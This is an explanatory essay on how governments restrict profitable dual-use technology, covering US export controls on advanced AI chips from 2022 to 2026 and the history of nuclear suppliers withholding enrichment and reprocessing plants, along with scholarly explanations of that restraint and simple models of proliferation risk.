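# Restricting profitable dual-use technology: nuclear non-proliferation and controls on AI chips

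## How governments restrict dual-use goods and AI chips

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. A centrifuge plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb, and chips that train a translation program can also model a nuclear explosion. Civilian demand is large and pays well, so a government that forbids its firms to sell dual-use technology gives up income, jobs and sometimes goodwill abroad. Governments do this when they judge that the harm a buyer could do outweighs the loss. They have long restricted nuclear trade, and from the 1970s the main supplier countries withheld the most sensitive fuel-making plants even from customers who were ready to pay. More recently, the United States has withheld the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China since October 2022, though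 it has changed its policy several times.

Governments usually restrict dual-use goods and AI chips through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Before granting a licence, officials can ask who is buying and for what purpose, and they can refuse.

### Lists, licences and buyers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods. It keeps a Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a class of goods by measurable properties and names the destinations for which exporters need a licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Destinations are grouped, and the important group for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same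 way.

A company that wants to ship a listed chip to such a destination applies to BIS, which decides under a review policy published in advance. A "presumption of approval" means BIS will normally grant the licence, a "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse, and "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Much of the policy depends on which of these standards applies. In January 2026, the US government opened the Chinese market to a far stronger chip by changing only the review standard, while keeping the chip on the list.

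A technical list cannot separate harmless buyers of a chip from dangerous ones, so the law also restricts sales according to the buyer and the use. The main end-user test is the Entity List, a register of named organisations that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the register. BIS had tied four of them to supercomputers that it believed were in use for nuclear explosive work. A listed firm can get around the register by buying through a subsidiary. BIS wrote a rule to cover the affiliates of some listed firms, then suspended it for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

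The end-use test requires a licence when the exporter knows that the goods will serve a particular purpose, such as a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that call for further inquiry, such as a customer whose website advertised the production of advanced chips before the 2022 rule came out.

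All of this depends on the seller being able to find out what the buyer is doing. In 2022 BIS argued that sellers often cannot do this in China. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, which makes it hard to tell which purchases will end up in weapons programmes. BIS therefore controlled whole classes of chips and machines for the whole country, whoever the customer. This makes the chip controls expensive, because most of the sales they stop are ordinary commercial ones.

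Another difficulty is that most AI chips never enter the United States. Engineers in California design them, a factory in Taiwan makes them, and other firms in Asia build them into servers. The foreign direct product rule brings such goods under American law. It applies to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such software or technology. Every advanced chip factory relies on American design software and American machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly all advanced chips in the world. BIS wrote two new versions of the rule in 2022, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers.

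The factory then has to work out what it is making and for whom. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory or packaging firm that exports an advanced processor to presume it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the exporter can show otherwise. The exporter can do this with a data sheet from a BIS-approved designer, or with an attestation from the factory or an approved packaging firm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

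BIS usually issues these measures as "interim final rules", which take effect at once or within weeks, and invites comments afterwards. Companies complained about this after 2022. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

### Why the controls fall on chips and the machines that make them

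Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits its training data. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An AI chip, usually a descendant of the graphics processor (GPU), does many thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of these chips, connected and running for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to millions of users takes more.

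Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of those on the open market, and its American rival AMD designs a much smaller share. Neither owns a factory for advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of them, two South Korean firms and one American firm make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments can therefore control the supply. But a country that cannot buy chips could use these machines to make its own, so the 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. BIS treated China's capacity to produce advanced chips domestically as a threat in itself, and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping a Chinese plant make them.

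### Measuring a chip

A control list needs a number that separates a forbidden chip from a permitted one. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the text of entry 3A090, as BIS published it in February 2025, defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers and add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The rate in a maker's data sheet already includes this doubling, so multiplying that rate by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number processed, gives the TPP. Including the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, for example, and their TPP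 is the same for both.

Nvidia rates the H200, a strong chip of its 2022–2024 generation, at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its data sheet also lists a figure twice as high, but that figure assumes that half of the numbers are zeros and does not count for TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

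The stricter part of entry 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H200's TPP. A less strict part begins at 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below that. The entry also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This prevents a seller from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each pass. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled if its density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below both thresholds.

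A November 2026 rule, described in the last part of the sequence below, also applies TPP to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing that threshold by one chip's TPP gives the number of such chips needed to reach it.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips that make up 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
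| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (the next generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

These servers usually hold eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 H200 servers. That is small compared with the clusters that train leading models.

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which matters a lot when a trained model is answering questions. Nvidia's H20 has a low TPP but faster memory than the H100, the company's flagship of 2022. Later rules added limits on memory for this reason.

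### The American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The sequence began on 7 October 2022, when BIS put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list for China, with a presumption of denial for most license applications. It also added the controls on supercomputers and chipmaking described above. The official reason was military. BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to run surveillance without regard for human rights. In the same text, BIS cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but as context for the military concern.

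The first version of the chip entry restricted only chips that met thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the condition on links with tests of TPP and density. It also began requiring licences to export chips to several dozen countries besides China, because it feared the chips would be sent on from there. For countries in this group that were not under an arms embargo, applications for most buyers carried a presumption of approval. Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau faced a presumption of denial wherever they operated. BIS explained that Chinese firms could otherwise set up data centres abroad and keep training their AI models there.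 The stated purpose was still to limit China's military modernisation, but BIS now put more weight on AI models themselves as tools for designing weapons.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of the rules. It set up worldwide licensing in three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, arms-embargoed countries remained shut out, and most other countries received quotas. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or about 50,000 chips with the H200's rating. The rule also placed the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers that training produces) under export control for the first time. The law firm Perkins Coie's note *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* summarises the official aim as balancing American technological leadership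 against misuse in weapons programmes, cyberattacks and human rights abuses.

The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it and would write a replacement. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with middle-tier countries. No replacement came for eighteen months, during which the rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

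The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese firms abroad to a different paragraph of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new text, companies asked whether the old requirement still existed (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a licence was required and had been since November 2023. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department left the rule's status unresolved.

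In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed its position and promised licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The government didn't publish a rule for either the licence requirement or the reversal. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, which is quick but gives outsiders little to examine.

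On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

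- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will delay no American order and take no factory capacity away from American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before each shipment.

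The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip that arrives from Taiwan for testing is an import. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes sending chips through a US laboratory as the way to collect a 25% tariff.

The official reasoning had changed considerably since 2022. BIS now justified the sales by the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and according to a statement in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 2022 rule had treated each advanced chip in China as a military risk, whereas the 2026 rule allows a large number of them, so long as American buyers come first and China's computing capability does not overtake America's. Tang and Tran conclude that the government had not decided whether it wanted to cap Chinese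 capability, slow it, or only shape the conditions of its growth. That seems right, and it makes the controls hard to judge because each aim implies a different measure of success.

An American licence also does not guarantee a sale. The first H200 chips reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, because Beijing was granting import permits case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

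### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

All of these rules covered the movement of chips, but a Chinese company could also leave the chips where they were and rent them over a network, known as remote access. The law had long allowed this. BIS said in an advisory opinion in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity is not an export, since no goods, code or controlled knowledge cross a border. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this history. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese firms from owning advanced chips in, say, Malaysia without a licence, but it did not stop a Malaysian firm from owning the chips and renting them to Chinese customers.

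The interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by controlling chip shipments, without declaring that renting is an export. Shippers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold applies to the computing power these customers receive, regardless of the data centre's total size.

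Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows how BIS tried to anticipate evasion. Networked sites that share work as a single whole count as one data centre. Switching chips from permitted customers to restricted ones also requires a licence, even if their current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt because the Commerce Department does not think they pose the same threat.

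Customers still have an incentive to stay under a threshold. Months before the rule, members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened pointed out that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold has to be about ten times lower than the job officials want to catch. The provision on linked sites deals with a single operator that splits its capacity, but it does less about a customer who rents modest amounts from ten unrelated operators.

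The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that chips sent there are at high risk of diversion to forbidden users. It exempts American companies that run data centres there. It also restores the older licence requirements for other countries of concern and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around the restrictions on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

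BIS also stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The Commerce Department was being criticized at the time for lax oversight. The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports about his ties to an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion. Nvidia soon warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal "significant but contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

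### Bills before Congress

The November rule applies to exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would close that route by extending BIS's authority to cloud computing services.

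The MATCH Act would press allied countries to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require controlled chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are running in, though early demonstrations of location checks were accurate only to within a few hundred miles.

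On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act as pending. By then, Huang had returned to Nvidia, and the November rule was still in force.

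## Why nuclear suppliers gave up profitable sales

The countries that began withholding fuel-making plants in the 1970s had spent the previous two decades competing for nuclear customers. Many official papers from that period are now public, but scholars still disagree about why the suppliers gave up the sales.

Two industrial processes, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, and the same kind of plant can raise it to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. A country that has reactors but neither process cannot produce fissile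 material. Suppliers could therefore stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and still sell reactors.

### An open market, 1953–1974

After the Second World War the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), a study based on archives in several countries, traces how that policy failed. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had their own expertise and few qualms about selling it. American officials decided they would have more influence over the trade as sellers, because they could then set conditions. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme offering nuclear help to countries that would forgo the bomb, and the Soviet Union soon started a similar one. The two powers also helped set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency uses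 inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check whether anyone has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons, but many members would not open their plants to it.

India bargained with nearly all the sellers. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would later neither confirm nor deny a Soviet deal. A British official had already complained that his country was running "a bad third" to the French and the Americans, and in 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. Canada sold India a larger one, CIRUS. The United States offered ten tons of heavy water for it, partly because it feared India would otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. An American company, Vitro International, helped design India's reprocessing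 plant, apparently without needing an export licence.

India also got the terms it wanted. It saw international safeguards as a way for the haves to keep down the have-nots. It refused them on its imports and accepted only separate agreements with each seller. It produced its first plutonium in 1964, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

By then the two superpowers had begun to work together on non-proliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promised civilian nuclear help to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, though India refused to sign. In 1970 the United States began to bring the main suppliers together in an informal body, the Zangger Committee, to decide which exports mattered most. In September 1974 the committee published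 a "trigger list" of items that suppliers could still sell, but whose sale triggered a requirement for safeguards.

### The London Club and the contested sales

The Indian test had shown that this was too weak, and several larger deals were already under negotiation. President Ford (1976) recalled in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that when he took office in 1974, he was concerned that some suppliers were offering looser conditions to gain a competitive advantage. The United States initiated a meeting of the main suppliers in London in April 1975. The group, known as the London Club, became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union.

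In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines that asked members not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. If a member sold one anyway, the buyer had to accept intrusive IAEA inspections. This made the group a supplier cartel, whose members agreed not to undercut one another's restrictions.

South Korea was an early test. In 1969 President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence, and President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking at least the means to build a bomb quickly. South Korea asked Canada for heavy-water reactors, which suited that purpose better than American ones, and France for a reprocessing plant. American officials first proposed a shared regional reprocessing centre. Seoul welcomed the idea, hoping to use it in bargaining over the other offers, so the Americans turned to the sellers. According to Gheorghe, France agreed to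 withdraw if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French plant. The United States threatened to end all nuclear trade and to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. The loss of financing was a serious threat, since the *Financial Times* had put the financing of an earlier American plant at $150 million. South Korea began to give way in January 1976.

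France had also contracted to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, and in August 1976 the Ford administration pressed it to drop that sale. President Giscard d'Estaing worried that the new group would damage France's standing as a leading nuclear supplier and its relations with customers. France backed out in 1978, before the plant was finished.

West Germany's agreement with Brazil, signed in June 1975, was the largest of the contested sales. It covered up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, for several billion dollars. The United States objected, but West Germany refused to cancel. In 1977 it said it would sign no more contracts for reprocessing plants, but it kept this one. Brazil later scaled down the programme, and only one of the eight reactors has ever started operating.

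### President Ford's decision of October 1976

The United States was meanwhile asking other governments to forgo reprocessing while its own industry was preparing to do it. On 28 October 1976 President Ford announced that "avoidance of proliferation must take precedence over economic interests". He said the country should no longer treat reprocessing as a necessary step in making nuclear power, and he put off its commercial use until governments could find a way to control the risks. He argued that policy at home had to be compatible with the American position abroad.

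Ford had already prohibited exports of reprocessing technology. He now asked all nations to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants for at least three years. In return, he offered a reliable supply of fuel, at fair prices, to customers that did without such plants. He admitted that the United States could not stop the trade alone, because it supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. If suppliers did not agree on common standards, he expected the trade to grow until nobody could stop it.

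The decision was a reversal. In the summer of 1976, two of Ford's senior advisers had forwarded a proposal for a US reprocessing programme and recommended starting work at once, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. The election partly explains the change. In a history on the website of the US broadcaster PBS, Rossin recalls that Ford's opponent, Jimmy Carter, had promised in September to stop the Barnwell plant, a full-sized commercial reprocessing facility then under construction. Ford made his statement in a campaign speech in Ohio, five days before the vote.

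Ford ranked non-proliferation first when doing so cost the United States relatively little. Barnwell's owners bore the most direct cost, and the immediate loss to the rest of the nuclear industry was small. A memorandum to Ford in the State Department records described reprocessing as "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years. It also noted that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting the uncertainty over reprocessing, and that six more states were about to vote on anti-nuclear measures. Ford expected the number of licensed American reactors to grow from 62 to between 145 and 160 by 1985, and he wanted the country to remain a major exporter of reactors and fuel.

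French and West German firms had more to lose. They were competing with established American suppliers and could offer fuel plants, which American companies could not. Ford seems to have recognised this, because he said twice that the United States sought no commercial advantage from the new controls.

Carter went further after he won the election. In 1977 the United States deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and redirected research money towards fuel cycles with a lower risk of proliferation, according to a British file in NonPro Archive's *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928* (2023).

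### Strong states lose more from a buyer's bomb

The American position was firmer than the French one, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig has an explanation for the difference. He argues that a new nuclear state threatens powerful countries more than weak ones. By a powerful country he means one that can project power over the buyer, which in practice means that it could invade. In a 2010 talk also entitled *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig listed what such a country loses when the buyer gets a bomb:

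- It can no longer intervene there safely.
- Its threats of force become less credible.
- Regional crises involving the new nuclear state may draw it in.
- It has to spend diplomatic, military and intelligence resources on the problem.
- Allies with their own bombs depend less on its protection.

A country that could never have invaded the buyer does not lose that option when the buyer gets a nuclear weapon. It may even gain if the weapon constrains a stronger rival.

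Three predictions follow. A state is less likely to help a country it can project power over, more likely to help one that shares an enemy with it, and less likely to help anyone if it relies on a superpower for protection. The third is because a superpower has interests almost everywhere, so it tries to stop other sellers as well.

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, used a new data set to test explanations for "sensitive" nuclear assistance, which means help with building a weapon, transfers of significant amounts of fissile material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. The data cover 1951 to 2000, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the training programme that supported his doctoral research. The possible recipients are all non-nuclear states, and the possible suppliers are the nuclear states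 and those that had mastered part of the fuel cycle. Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position was the best predictor of assistance and that the data did not support economic explanations. The IGERT summary is slightly less categorical, reporting that economic need and dependence on trade had a small influence and that states sometimes sold for gain, though not when the sale undermined their own security.

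The case histories in Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) help explain the result. Suppliers often gave this kind of help at little or no charge, so profit was clearly not their motive in those cases. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union "loaned" China the main components of an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. But sensitive assistance is rare, with only six suppliers and twelve recipients in the data, and some of it was deliberate help with a weapon. The evidence is therefore strong on why states arm a friend, but weaker on why a government lets its firms compete for a commercial contract.

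Most nuclear trade was ordinary civilian trade, which suppliers never gave up. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He concludes that governments use these agreements to strengthen allies and build ties with the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also use them to support other democracies. If he is right, a supplier that wants influence has a reason to keep selling reactors even after it stops selling the plants that make fissile material.

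### More sellers make for weaker conditions

Gheorghe gives commerce a much larger role. Her model has three kinds of participant. Buyers want the technology for a bomb, or at least the ability to build one at short notice. Suppliers want market share. "Thwarters", her term for the great powers, want to prevent dangerous sales.

A buyer that faces many suppliers can set them against one another. Gheorghe illustrates this with a buyer that has ten possible suppliers and invites four at a time to compete. The number of different groups of four is

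10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

and she counts each group as a possible bid. With only five suppliers, the same formula gives five groups. Doubling the number of sellers therefore gives the buyer 42 times as many contests to stage.

The calculation shows how fast a buyer's options multiply but not how far sellers will relax their conditions, and two sellers can be enough to weaken them. If one seller insists on inspections and the other does not, a buyer that wants a bomb will choose the second. The stricter seller then loses the contract without preventing anything, and has a reason to ask for less next time. The same pressure exists when a buyer talks to only one seller, since both know the buyer could go elsewhere. Competition also lowers prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons programme.

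Romania used this method for years. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a power reactor on condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return the spent fuel, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium. Romania negotiated with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany instead. Canada's offer was so generous that the director general of the company making it asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract, for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one. Romania later wanted "hot cells", shielded chambers for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. In 1978 it bought them from a French firm, which charged less than its American competitor and asked for less intrusive inspections.

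A cartel removes the incentive to relax conditions on sales, because a seller that refuses a dangerous sale no longer expects a rival to make it. Gheorghe argues that the great powers can organise one only when they are not competing too hard for security. She expects the weakest control when several great powers are intense rivals, better control when two superpowers have tolerable relations, and the best control when there is only one superpower. To test this, she listed the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2014. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants were largely unrestricted until 1974 and fell sharply after the suppliers' group formed. It is harder to tell whether the restrictions also limited the number of nuclear states.

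### Superpowers policing their own allies

Once France and China had the bomb, they became much harder for their superpower allies, the United States and the Soviet Union, to manage. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that this experience persuaded both superpowers that more nuclear allies would be a liability and that it was worth paying to prevent them.

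Their paper uses a game-theoretic model, which works out what each state would do given what it expects the others to do. It combines two familiar accounts of the NPT, one in which the treaty is a bargain that most countries accept willingly because they would rather have no bomb than live among many nuclear neighbours, and another in which it is a cartel that the superpowers impose. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty depends on both willing compliance and coercion, because a few states would still want a bomb and have to be coerced, but the superpowers can manage this only if nearly everyone else complies without coercion. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, explain that the two superpowers had to act together so that they could share the burden of enforcement and neither had to worry that the other would take advantage of its restraint.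 Coe and Vaynman also report that the theory's predictions fit a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty.

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who contributed to the same forum, doubts that quarrels with France and China caused the change. He thinks the Soviet Union was worried above all about West Germany, and he gives more weight to the growth of the Soviet arsenal in the 1960s. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, it became too dangerous for Washington to share control of nuclear weapons with its allies. Both sides also wanted to stabilise Europe, so non-proliferation became one part of a wider settlement.

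### Where the explanations conflict

Kroenig and Gheorghe disagree most clearly about money, and the French sales offer the best comparison of their accounts. France could not invade South Korea, Pakistan or Romania, so on Kroenig's theory it had little to fear if they built bombs. That explains why France was willing to sell, but not why it wanted compensation for withdrawing from South Korea or why it undercut an American firm in Romania. Gheorghe's account fits those details better. The two accounts are compatible if strategic danger determines whether a government will consider a sale at all, and competition determines the terms it will accept. West Germany is harder for Kroenig to explain, because it depended on American protection as much as any country and still kept its contract with Brazil.

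Power alone does not easily explain when suppliers changed their policies. The United States could already project power over much of the world in the 1950s, when it was helping India, and its power did not suddenly increase in 1974. Something else must have changed its policy, perhaps relations with Moscow, experience with nuclear allies or the shock of the Indian test. The Soviet Union also became more cautious. It helped China, a neighbour and ally, until 1960, but in 1967 it was trying to keep plutonium away from Romania. A shared enemy can explain the help to China, but the later caution fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the superpowers learned from experience.

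In a later article, Kroenig tests his theory against the idea that states mainly oppose their enemies having the bomb. The American treatment of South Korea, an ally with American troops on its soil, is hard to reconcile with that idea. Romania, however, shows the limits of collusion. It belonged to the Soviet alliance and its leaders were openly sceptical of the NPT, yet in 1976 the United States was still discussing selling it hot cells.

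Gheorghe's theory does not easily explain the early 1980s. If intense rivalry prevents great powers from running a cartel, the suppliers' group should have weakened when relations between Washington and Moscow broke down again. But Gheorghe quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who writes that the two governments cooperated on the group without interruption throughout the Cold War. That suggests a shared interest strong enough to survive their hostility, which is closer to Coe and Vaynman's view. Gheorghe's theory fits the period after 1991 better. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened American non-proliferation policy, because countries outside the treaty could no longer evade pressure by exploiting the division between the superpowers.

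Rivalry could still override non-proliferation in a particular country. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against them. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". In 1981 China, which like Pakistan regarded India as an enemy, began to supply Pakistan with highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design.

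## The view that every additional holder makes catastrophe more likely

China and the United States both judged Pakistan's nuclear programme by whether Pakistan was a useful friend. Another view of non-proliferation gives more weight to the number of holders than to who they are. Each new holder adds some risk, because even a friendly, stable government that the supplier trusts completely can misread a radar screen, mishandle a warhead or lose power to a less careful successor.

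### Counting holders and pairs

Suppose that every country with nuclear weapons has the same chance p of causing a disaster in any given year, and that each country's chance is independent of the others'. One country gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. For n countries to get through T years, all nT country-years have to pass safely. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

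1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The table gives the results over 50 years for nine countries (the present number of nuclear states) and for 25. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value.

| Yearly chance per country (p) | 9 countries | 25 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | almost 100% |

The historical record makes the bottom row unlikely. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for about 500 country-years between them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If p were 1%, the chance of a run this long without a disaster would be less than 1%. The chance would be about 61% if p were 0.1% and 95% if p were 0.01%, so the record does little to distinguish between those two values.

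Wars need two sides, so the number of pairs matters too. Nine countries form 36 pairs, and 25 countries form 300. Suppose each pair had a 0.025% chance of nuclear war each year. Nine countries would again face a 36% risk over 50 years, but 25 countries would face 98%. This calculation overstates the danger, because many pairs, such as Britain and France, have nothing to fight about. The risk comes mostly from hostile pairs, and their number depends on which countries acquire the weapons.

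### Accidents in complicated systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A small fault can then set off others before anyone understands what is happening. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add more parts that can interact.

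Nuclear forces fit this description. Sensors, communications and weapons depend on one another, and a missile's short flight leaves leaders only minutes to decide. One country's accident can look like an attack to another. The risks are then not independent, and a single failure can grow into a much larger disaster than the formula suggests.

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such failures in the American nuclear forces, which had more money and experience than any newcomer would have. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

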